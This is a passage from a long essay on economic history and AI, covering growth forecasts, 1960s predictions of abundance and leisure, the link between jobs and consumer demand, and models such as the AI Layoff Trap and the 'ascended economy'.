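A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that even the fast simulation is too slow. In a later run of it, growth reached 13 percent by 2040, while he expected at least 30 percent. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. Bayesian Investor thinks machines that can learn almost any task will not leave a long tail of hard tasks that take decades to automate. He expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030.

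The paper gives examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor predicted that AI would beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. That qualification is important because work can be essential to a decent society but not to growth. Dementia care is an example, since factories could build more factories without it.

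He also went too far in claiming that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expected energy to become the new limit, and a shortage of energy would hold back output just as a shortage of electricians does. Who gets paid would change, though, because scarce tasks earn high returns. If electricity were scarce, the money would go to the owners of power stations.

Radiologists are one example of how this has affected workers so far. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

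Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objected that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines across the board, whereas real inventors work on bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Waymo's owners, for example, spent billions on a single weak link, driving. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI, and software "workers" whose number can grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey doubted that parameters fitted to the past forty years would hold at all under AI. But he admitted that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

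*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model from the same year in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do every task. The two sides therefore agree on most of the logic but disagree about how soon machines will take over the last important tasks.

A survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

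In 2026 there was some evidence for both sides. AI had spread to most cognitive work within a few years, far faster than past automation, which Jones and Tonetti found took over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Robots still could not do an electrician's job, and a forecast that they will by 2030 resembles the many forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s that named a date and came true decades late or not at all.

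Growth figures may not settle the argument soon. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow simulation with machines eventually doing every task, with people keeping 3 percent of tasks forever, and with people's share of tasks shrinking towards zero without reaching it. In the long run these lead respectively to explosive growth, near-stagnation and something in between, but for the first 75 years the three paths are almost identical.

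## Did people run out of things to buy, or turn to leisure?

Forecasts of fast growth assume that people will want whatever a richer economy can make, but several writers of the 1960s doubted this. They reasoned that a family can eat only so many dinners and drive only so many cars, while output per hour rises every year. Eventually people would own everything they wanted, and further gains in productivity would lead to unsold goods and lost jobs, or to shorter hours. According to Akst, the sociologist David Riesman thought the middle class had already lost "the zest for possessions".

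### What would a family do with $112,000?

In a March 1966 review of Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation*, Robert Heilbroner argued that people would eventually run out of things to buy. Simon had projected that the average family would have $28,000 a year by 2006, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner extended the projection to $56,000 by 2025 and $112,000 by 2045. He thought human nature would have imposed a ceiling on demand by then, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium". He argued that new occupations for displaced workers would only postpone the problem, because even a country that employed most of its people as psychiatrists and artists would reach the ceiling.

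Simon wrote back that he had great respect for people's ability, "given a little advance warning", to find reasonable ways of spending $112,000, or twice that, without vomiting. He wondered whether Heilbroner was really worried about the "common man", and suggested that people think of leisure as time when they improve their own minds and everyone else gets drunk. Later, in *The Automation Bogy*, published in *Dissent*, he pointed out that the jobless people in this future could not afford enough food to make them vomit.

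Heilbroner conceded in The New York Review of Books that the ceiling was not imminent. He expected it "in 50 to 75 years", or between 2016 and 2041.

The table below compares Simon's incomes with Census Bureau figures. Average family income in 1966 was $8,395, according to *Mean Family Income in the United States* in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The table increases that figure by the after-inflation growth in FRED's *Real Mean Family Income in the United States*. It does the same for the median family, using FRED's *Real Median Family Income in the United States*. All amounts are in 1966 dollars, and the projection for 2025 is Heilbroner's extension.

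| Year | Projected average | Actual average | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | | $8,400 | $7,500 |
| 1986 | $14,000 | $11,300 | $9,500 |
| 2006 | $28,000 | $14,500 | $11,000 |
| 2025 | $56,000 | $18,800 | $13,600 |

The average family's income passed $14,000 in 2000, fourteen years later than forecast. If incomes go on growing as they have since 1966, it will reach $28,000 in about 2055, half a century late. Families have become smaller, so income per person grew somewhat faster, but not nearly fast enough to match the forecast.

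Simon's figures double in twenty years, which takes growth of about 3.5 percent a year, though Heilbroner wrote that Simon had assumed 3 percent. Simon seems to have started from about $7,000, the average in 1963. Reaching $28,000 by 2006 from the true 1966 average would have taken 3.1 percent a year, so Heilbroner's figure was about right for the full forty years. Actual growth was 1.4 percent a year.

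### Is there a ceiling?

Because incomes grew so slowly, the average family has never come near the $112,000 that alarmed Heilbroner, about $910,000 in 2025 money. Some evidence comes from the more than one in ten American families who have at least Simon's $28,000, about $227,000 in 2025 money. These families spend more than others on almost everything. They also save more, so their desire for goods is weaker, but it has not run out.

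Americans as a whole show no sign of running out of things to buy. Their saving fell from about 11 percent of after-tax income in the mid-1960s to about 5 percent in 2025, but it should have risen if they had nearly everything they wanted. Prices were also rising by almost 4 percent a year in late 2026, ten years into Heilbroner's window, whereas a glut of goods should push them down.

Heilbroner was right that people's demand for any one thing has limits, but wrong to conclude that their total demand does too. Food took about 17 percent of Americans' after-tax income in 1960 and about 11 percent in the 2020s, and people spent the difference on other things. Akst names health care, higher education and pets as expenses that the thinkers of the 1960s did not foresee. But in a discussion printed in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the economist Martin Shubik called talk of abundance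 "nonsense", because a country that spent a million dollars per person on health, education and welfare would still have to decide who got what.

John Maynard Keynes had made a more careful version of the argument a generation earlier, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbours. He thought people could satisfy the first kind but perhaps never the second. On this view, total demand need not have a ceiling. Keynes predicted only that people with enough to live on would start to prefer other things to earning more.

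So Heilbroner's argument failed, because one of its steps is false. It is still unknown whether some ceiling exists at incomes that no country has reached, but that may change. If incomes grew by 10 percent a year, as in the fastest simulations of an economy run by AI, the average American family would reach an income of $910,000 in under twenty years.

### The growth that both sides expected

Simon and Heilbroner disagreed about whether Americans could use the coming wealth, but both expected it to come, as did most other people in the debate. The Ad Hoc Committee told the president that the fast productivity growth of the early 1960s would become even faster, as The American Interest notes. In Commentary, Ben Seligman listed growth rates of 2, 3 and then 3.6 percent a year as though they would keep rising.

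The forecasters were extrapolating from years of fast income growth. The average family's income grew by 3.0 percent a year after inflation between 1953 and 1966, and by 3.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1966. Only the faster rate would double incomes in twenty years.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a forecasting research group, made the same assumption in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, infers that they expected productivity to grow by 3 percent a year. At that rate, output would have risen by about 150 percent by 2000 with no change in hours, but the actual rise was about 85 percent. A forecaster whom Veal cites was still assuming 3.3 percent in 1980, after the boom had ended.

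Kahn and Wiener also listed a hundred inventions they considered likely by 2000. Some thirty years later, the economist John Kay reviewed the list in *The future is not what it used to be* and found that they had done well on electronics, including fax machines and pocket phones, and badly on almost everything else. Nobody commuted by personal flying platform or lived in an undersea colony. He suggested that progress in one industry had misled people about the pace of change in the rest, and that the poor productivity figures were therefore correct. Some of the forecasts he laughed at came true later. He wished the forecast of effective appetite control had been right, and by the 2020s millions of people were injecting drugs that provided it, and battery-powered cars, another of his examples, were common.

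The growth assumption failed. Part of the postwar spurt in growth had come from people leaving farms for factories, as Daniel Bell noted at the time, and that shift could happen only once. People also assumed, though they rarely said so, that the typical family would get its share of the growth. From 1966 to 2025, average family income grew by 1.4 percent a year but median family income by only 1.0 percent, because the richest families gained most.

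### A fifteen-hour week

Keynes predicted in 1930 that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought people would still need some work to be content, and that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough for most of them. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, which borrows Keynes's title, judges that rich countries were on course to meet or beat the income forecast by 2030, but that people work far more than Keynes thought likely. Bibow also doubts that Keynes meant fifteen hours to be normal by 2030, since he spoke of a gradual change over "many ages".

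The forecasters of the 1960s expected change to come sooner. In 1961 the futurist Robert Theobald, who later signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, asked whether Americans could cope if they used their ability to triple or quadruple their living standards by 2000 and cut their working hours "to the same extent". He seems to have counted the same productivity gains twice. To have three or four times as much while working a third or a quarter as long, people would have to produce 9 to 16 times as much per hour. That would take productivity growth of 6 or 7 percent a year for 39 years, about double the fastest rate of the time.

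Kahn and Wiener started from 2,000 hours a year for a more or less full-time worker and wrote that this would fall to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000 if the postwar trend continued. But they thought people would probably begin to take more of their gains as leisure, in which case hours might drop below 1,500 or even 1,000. Akst's statement that Kahn predicted a four-day week with 13 weeks of vacation seems to come from one of their several scenarios, in which people worked 147 days a year. Kahn and Wiener also expected a median family income of $21,000 by 2000, according to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*. The actual figure was about $10,900 in 1966 dollars.

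The average employed American, counting part-timers, worked about 1,830 hours in 2000. Kahn and Wiener's simple extrapolation was therefore close, although full-time workers still worked around 2,000 hours. But their speculation about a turn to leisure was wrong. They had noticed that Americans had taken very little of their postwar gains as leisure, and Veal found no reason in the book to expect this to change.

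Holidays did not grow to the eight weeks in another of their scenarios. American law still requires no paid holiday, and workers who get it typically have about 11 days after a year in the job. The share of adults with a job also rose from 57 percent in 1966 to 64 percent in 2000, mostly because more women took paid work, so the average adult spent more hours at work than before.

Some people had expected this. The political scientist Sebastian de Grazia wrote in 1962 that wise men had wrongly promised more free time every half-century since the industrial revolution. But a 1967 newspaper article reprinted by Gizmodo credited him with forecasting an average work week of 31 hours by 2000, and perhaps as few as 21. Either he had changed his mind or the newspaper had left out his doubts. In 1970 the journalist Gilbert Burck argued in *Fortune* that as making goods took less time, people would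 spend the time saved providing services to each other, and he was largely right.

### Why the week stopped shrinking

Slow growth explains only part of why the leisure forecasts failed. Angry Bear's *May Day*, a blog post about shorter hours, quotes a forecast from the 1950s that the 32-hour week would reach the whole economy outside farming in about 25 years. The forecaster assumed that productivity would grow by 2 or 3 percent a year and that workers would keep taking 60 percent of the gain as income and 40 percent as time off. Productivity did grow by 2.4 percent a year from 1954 to 1979. Forty percent of that is about 1 percent a year, enough to cut a 40-hour week to about 31 or 32 hours over the period. Free time did not grow that much, so workers must have stopped taking 40 percent of their gains as time off.

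Why they stopped is harder to settle. *Revisiting Keynes*, a book edited by Pecchi and Piga, collects economists' attempts to explain it. The textbook answer is that a raise has two opposing effects. It makes people richer, so they can afford more time off, but each hour off also costs them more in lost pay. The first effect was stronger up to the 1940s, but there was no guarantee that it would remain so.

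Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* (2012) blames inequality, because the well-off took most of the gains after the 1980s. That may explain why many workers could not afford shorter hours in recent decades, but it can't explain the postwar years, when pay rose quickly for nearly everyone. John Kenneth Galbraith noted in 1967 that average weekly earnings in industry had nearly doubled over some thirty years while actual working hours had hardly changed. He thought advertising had persuaded people to want goods more than time. Bibow adds that leisure itself became an industry, selling holidays and entertainment that people must earn money to enjoy. This fits Keynes's worry about relative needs fairly well.

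Europe is the best evidence that working hours did not have to stay long. In the 1960s West Germans worked at least as long as Americans. By 2023 the average German worker worked about 1,340 hours a year, a quarter fewer than the average American, though productivity in the two countries was similar. Some of the gap exists because part-time work is more common in Germany. European governments and unions also secured long paid holidays, and Bibow also points to cheaper education and stronger welfare states. American employers often pay for health insurance per worker, which makes one person working 40 hours cheaper than two working 20.

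### Where the leisure went

Americans did gain free time, though mostly outside the working week that forecasters focused on. In the mid-1960s a 65-year-old man could expect to live about 13 more years. By 2023 that figure was about 18, and men on average stopped work slightly younger. Young people spent longer in education. Washing machines, ready meals and smaller families cut the hours women spent on housework. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst compared time diaries from 1965 and 2003 and estimated that men had gained at least six hours of leisure a week and women at least four.

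Less educated people gained the most leisure, some of them only because they had lost their jobs. Highly educated men gained the least, and their leisure later declined, though they still had 33.2 hours a week in 2007, according to Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014).

The leisure forecast therefore failed for the working week, much more in America than in Europe, but partly came true over a whole lifetime. Kahn and Wiener had imagined that in a leisured society 70 or 80 percent of people would become "gentlemen" and seriously take up chess, music, languages and philosophy. In 2012, according to *Fortune*, Americans with full-time jobs watched 1.82 hours of television on a weekday and 3.05 on a weekend day, or about fifteen hours a week.

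## Would firms run out of consumers, or stop needing them?

In 1966 Robert Heilbroner worried that families would have more money than they could spend. Union leaders had a more immediate worry, that people would want plenty of things but have no wages to buy them, so firms that replaced their workers would also lose their customers.

A newer fear is that firms won't need those customers. If machines do the work and a few people own the machines, firms could sell to the owners and to each other, and ignore everyone else. The usual reply to the union leaders is that the owners will do the buying. That may be true, but the newer fear is of an economy where only the owners buy.

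### Reuther and the robots

In the best-known version of the story, Henry Ford II shows Walter Reuther, the car workers' union leader, around an automated factory in the 1960s. Ford asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars.

O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, traced the story back further. Reuther did say he had had a similar conversation in the early 1950s, but with an unnamed "company official". The earliest evidence comes from a conference on automation that his union, the UAW-CIO, held in November 1954. The union published a report to that conference, *Automation* (1955), with an introduction by Reuther. By March 1956 *Time* was calling the exchange a legend and setting it in Ford's engine plant in Cleveland. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET in 2016, thought the story was probably apocryphal. The version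 with Henry Ford II probably is, but Reuther was telling the story himself within a few years of the supposed conversation, so the conversation with the official may well have happened.

Reuther wanted firms to keep paying people while machines replaced them. According to *The CIO Faces Automation*, a report in *Dissent* on a 1955 union conference, he said this would provide "a stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the change. That June, Ford agreed to top up the unemployment pay of workers it laid off. In 1967 Reuther told Congress that firms should also share their profits. He argued, in testimony that CESJ reprints, that profit sharing would not raise costs because a firm knows its profit only after its customers have paid.

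Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, called fears like Reuther's "just plain silly" in Time's *AUTOMATION* (1955). He calculated that a 1955 car, made at 1955 wages with the tools of 1908, would cost over $65,000. That was more than ten years' pay for a car worker, when a new Ford cost about $2,000. Machines had created most of the industry's customers by making cars cheap. Fairless also pointed out that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79 percent in the 1940s despite the spread of dial phones. This was a worse example, because their number fell for most of the next seventy years, to under 5,000.

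People often make Reuther's point with another story, that Henry Ford raised pay to $5 a day in 1914 so that his workers could buy his cars. The economist David Henderson replied on Econlib that Ford's workers were probably well under 1 percent of his possible buyers, and that Ford more likely raised pay to stop them from quitting. A reader added the writer Tim Worstall's calculation that the raise cost about $9 million a year, while selling a Model T to all 14,000 workers every year would have brought in less than $8 million, before the cost of building the cars.

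So a firm cannot profit by paying its own workers to be its customers, and it loses very few customers when it dismisses those workers. But Reuther was talking about employers as a group, who pay most of the people who buy their products.

### Income through jobs

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution turned Reuther's remark into a theory in 1964. It argued that most Americans could buy things only because someone in the family had a job. The committee called people without jobs, who lived on small welfare payments, "minimum consumers". Firms did not make the goods these people would have bought, so other workers lost their jobs and spent less too. The committee concluded that the "income-through-jobs link" was now the main brake on what machines could produce. It wanted every family to have an adequate income as a right.

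The committee estimated in its memorandum that output had to grow by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level, for a total of $130 to $150 billion over three years. It said that demand had proved impossible to raise fast enough. But from 1963 to 1966 output grew by about $175 billion, or nearly $130 billion after inflation, and unemployment fell from 5.7 to 3.8 percent. The committee was roughly right about how much growth was needed but wrong to think it was out of reach, although war orders supplied some of it.

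Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), a Marxist response, agreed with the committee's analysis and went further. It claimed that firms had put about 70 percent of their gains from that year's tax cut into automation equipment, which was itself made in automated plants, so the money never reached workers. But American factories added well over a million workers in the next two years, and machines were still far from being able to build other machines without people.

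Since then, government payments to individuals have grown from about 7 percent of Americans' personal income in the mid-1960s to about 18 percent in the 2020s. This has weakened the link between jobs and income, but mostly for old people, who receive most of the money as pensions and medical care. In 1970, the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's proposal for a modest guaranteed income for families with children, but it failed in the Senate.

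### Martin Ford against Paul Krugman

Martin Ford returned to the argument in his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, where he pictured the mass market as a tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a person, and its brightness is that person's buying power. Businesses line the walls and earn money from the lights that stop at them. When machines replace workers, their lights dim, and the businesses that saved on wages have fewer bright lights to sell to.

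In December 2012 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that smart machines might lead to a society that "grows ever richer" while all the gains went to whoever owned the robots. Ford (2013), in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*, answered that this could not last:

1. Someone eventually buys every product for its own sake, and only people and governments do this. Businesses buy things in order to make other things.
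2. A worker is also a consumer, but a robot is not. It uses electricity and spare parts, which are costs of production.
3. If machines take most jobs, most people will have too little income to buy much.
4. Owners will then shut down the robots, because nobody is buying what they make.

Ford's solution was a guaranteed income, paid for mainly by taxing the owners of the robots.

Step 4 does not follow, because the owners can buy what the robots make. One of Ford's readers pointed out that England had a booming market for consumer goods in the 17th and 18th centuries, when most people could afford few or none of them. Another mentioned a 2005 Citigroup research note about "plutonomy", an economy in which the rich drive growth.

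Krugman made the same point that January, though he was answering the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who thought inequality was holding back the recovery. Krugman wrote that a country could in principle have full employment based on yachts, luxury cars and celebrity chefs. He also noted that Americans had not saved more as inequality rose, which they would have done if the rich were failing to spend.

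### Where the wages go

Suppose a firm pays a worker $100, and the worker spends $95 of it. If the firm replaces the worker with a machine that costs $40 to run, the suppliers of the machine and its electricity get $40, and the firm's owners keep the other $60. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, its customers get the $60 instead and can spend it on something else, so either way someone still receives the $100.

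But the new recipients may spend less of it. If they spend $65, consumer spending falls by $30. Total spending then stays the same only if someone borrows the extra savings and invests them, or if the government spends more, and either can fail to make up the difference.

Lower prices don't help people much if they spend little on the goods that get cheaper. Cheaper electronics do little for a family that spends most of its income on housing, food and medical care. Someone with no income cannot buy even very cheap goods.

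Owners' savings may not lead to investment either. Normally a central bank can cut interest rates until enough people want to borrow. But the Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years, and unemployment was still close to 8 percent at the end of 2012. Firms with too few customers had little reason to expand, however cheap the loans were. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi have argued that since the 1980s the extra savings of the richest Americans mostly financed borrowing by the government and other households, not new investment. Ford similarly complained in 2013 that Americans were paying for their spending with debt.

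Government spending is the most reliable solution to a shortage of consumers, but politicians have to agree to it. The United States lost about 20 million jobs to the pandemic in April 2020, yet total personal income rose by more than 10 percent that month because the government sent people cheques and raised unemployment pay.

The payments later contributed to high inflation, which peaked at 9 percent in 2022, partly because firms could not produce or ship enough goods. Shortages would be less of a problem in the economy Ford feared, where machines could easily make more and only buyers were missing. Governments could give people money to buy the extra output without raising prices much. The difficulty would be political, because the owners might block the payments.

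### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) turned Reuther's worry into a mathematical model. In the model, firms destroy their own market even though all of them can see it happening, because each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers and split sales equally. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves 3. The worker then spends 10 less on the ten firms' products, so each firm loses 1. The firm that automated gains a net 2, while the other nine lose 9 between them. The table shows how one firm's profit changes depending on what the others do.

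| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine each replace a worker |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | 0 | −9 |
| This firm replaces its worker | +2 | −7 |

Each firm is better off by 2 if it automates, whatever the others do, so all ten automate. Each ends up 7 worse off than if none had, and the workers have lost their pay. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

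The lost sales per worker come from a short formula:

lost sales = λ × (1 − η) × wage

Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on this industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover from new jobs or benefits. The example fits a wage of 10, AI that costs 7, and workers who spent all their pay on this industry's products and recovered none of the pay they lost.

A firm automates if it saves more than its own share of the lost sales. In the example, automating saves a firm 3 and reduces total sales by 10. With four firms in the market, each would automate, because its share of the loss would be only 2.5. With three firms, each share would be 3.33, so none would automate. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and keep its workers. More competition therefore makes the problem worse.

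Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's competitors, which is 9 in the example. The firm would then face the full cost of 10 and would automate only if doing so saved more than that.

They also tested other policies. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so firms make the same choice as before. A tax on profits shrinks the gain and the loss from automating in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their choice either. Sharing profits with workers, as Reuther wanted, helps somewhat because workers spend part of their share on the industry's products. Retraining and insurance against lost wages also help because they reduce the lost sales. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, the right tax on automation would be zero.

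The trap depends on where the money goes. In the example, a firm stops paying a wage of 10, pays 7 for AI and keeps 3, and nobody spends any of this 10 on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend some of their gains on those products, but even if the owners in the example spent all 3, they would replace less than a third of the lost sales. The model does not track the 7 paid for AI, which becomes income for engineers, electricity companies and chip makers. If they and the owners spent the whole 10 on the industry's products, sales would not fall.

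The paper's illustrative numbers are less alarming. The wage is 10, AI costs 3 to do the same work, workers spend half their pay in the industry, and replaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. A firm then saves 7 for each worker it replaces, while the industry loses only 3.5 in sales, so firms gain as a group. The model still produces too much automation because each further task is harder to automate than the one before. By its formulas, a very large number of competing firms would automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profit. The extra lost sales and installation costs would return profits to their level before automation.

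Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their simplifications understate the problem, because layoffs in one industry also take customers from other industries. This is true, but the model also leaves out spending that shifts from one industry to others, interest rate cuts by a central bank, and investment booms. It counts money rather than goods, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that when prices fall, each dollar buys more, so people may be better off than the model suggests.

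They began with cases such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so they suggest that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign that the trap was real. They do not claim that this has happened yet. In 2025, American corporate profits were still close to their highest share of output on record. The argument about what competing firms would do is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the trap has affected a whole economy.

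### Companies that serve no one

*Beyond Automation* also warned of a nearly opposite outcome, in which a powerful oligarchy might keep control of the machines and decide on what terms the "unwanted" mass of people could survive, if at all. These rulers would not need the masses as customers.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave this idea its best-known modern form in a 2016 review on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was reviewing *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by computer copies of human minds. Alexander suggested that the economy needs people only as workers, investors and consumers, and that it could become more efficient by replacing them in each role.

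Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* gives the example of a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises its profits. Then an investment fund run by an algorithm buys it. Finally, the company stops selling batteries for family cars and sells them for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could go on building mines, factories and robots without serving anyone.

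In Alexander's simplest version, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever, even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

He doubted that anyone would build this on purpose. The first companies sold things to people, and later ones sold things to those companies, so each exists because of some human demand. Human investors also provided the original money. He thought a closed loop could arise only by accident, or through small errors that add up over a long chain of companies. His example of an accident was a book about fly genetics that two sellers' pricing programs pushed above $20 million in 2011. Each program set its price as a multiple of the other's, so both kept rising. The sellers found no buyer at that price, so the loop involved prices but no trade.

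A reader called Graeme objected that nobody can replace the consumer. Even if AI made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still own the machines and want things. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy would lose all human purpose, but it offers no reassurance to the billions who own nothing. Hanson also replied, in *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, but he mainly argued that lives devoted to work can be worth living.

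Danaher pointed out that people who call an automated economy "unsustainable" can mean either that it would break down, as Reuther and Ford feared, or that it could run indefinitely but would no longer be worth having. Alexander's economy is unsustainable only in the second sense.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a version that does not depend on a closed loop. They argued that companies, governments and culture have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces these, people's share of income would fall, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. This could happen without any AI intending harm. People might grow richer for a while, which would make the change hard to notice.

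Oil companies have already prospered in countries where they had little need for local workers or customers. In Equatorial Guinea, they hired few local people and sold almost everything abroad. The country became one of the richest in Africa per person after oil was found there in the 1990s, yet in 2006 about three-quarters of its people were poor. Norway also grew rich from oil but shared the money widely, and the main difference was that it already had a government that answered to voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could weaken this accountability, because governments that no longer need people's taxes or labour have less reason to listen to them.

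### Can investment replace consumption?

Ford argued that every chain of purchases must end with a person or a government. The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had taken the opposite view in 1905. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one, who would run them and use them to make more machines, and capital would keep growing. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that reinvests everything except what its workers need to live, and showed that it can keep growing. If the workers were robots, this economy would not need to make anything for people.

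A simple calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose an economy's machines are worth three years of its output, and 5 percent of them wear out each year. If it invests 30 percent of its output, its stock of machines grows by 5 percent a year. If it invests 90 percent, the stock grows by 25 percent a year. If machines can do all the work, output grows at the same rate as the stock. With 90 percent invested, people would get only 10 percent of output, but after about twelve years this would be more than 70 percent of the slower-growing economy's output. Heavy investment therefore need not be bad for consumers, provided they eventually get their share.

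Machines in 2026 still needed people, so extra machines eventually added less and less output. China is the best real example. For about twenty years it invested more than 40 percent of its output, while households consumed less than 40 percent. Growth slowed from around 10 percent a year in the 2000s to about 5 percent by the mid-2020s. Developers were left with millions of unsold flats, and factory prices fell from late 2022 through 2025. Investment took the place of consumption for a long time, but much of it went into things only people could use.

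Investment has recently supported American growth too. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computers and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4 percent of output. That overstates its effect, because the United States imported many of the computers. The spending also still depended on expected customers, because investors were counting on people and firms to pay for AI later.

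Ford was wrong that investment must eventually stop without consumers, at least if machines can do all the work. But somebody still has to want the investment. Owners usually invest to spend more later, though they could also do it for power or to see their companies grow. Alexander suggested that people might also set up organisations with fixed goals, such as a charity that funds mathematics forever. He thought these would stay unimportant as long as they held little of the money.

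### Who does the spending?

American consumer spending grew from about 59 percent of output in the mid-1960s to about 68 percent in 2025, even though workers' share of income fell. If lost wages were depriving firms of customers, consumer spending should have fallen as a share of output.

Workers' share of income did fall, by about nine percentage points in private business between 2000 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which leaves out farms, fell below 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists disagree about the causes, which may include automation, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. Some of the decline comes from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit.

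Spending kept rising partly because households saved less and received more from the government and from their investments. The country also imported more than it exported, so Americans could consume more than they produced. Economists gave Reuther and Ford replies of this kind, and so far those replies have held up. But households can't keep cutting their saving forever, and the other sources depend on politics and on who owns shares.

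There is better evidence that firms depend increasingly on the rich. Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of American earners accounted for about half of all consumer spending in 2025, up from a little over a third thirty years earlier. The government's survey of household spending puts their share at only about a quarter. Moody's infers spending from income and wealth, so it may count some things that are not consumption, while the survey probably misses much of what rich people buy. The true figure is likely in between.

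Share ownership is more unequal than spending. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, though pension funds spread ownership of some other shares more widely. If profits almost entirely replaced wages, with no new taxes or payments, firms might still sell everything they made, but the other nine-tenths of households would own little to pay for what they buy.
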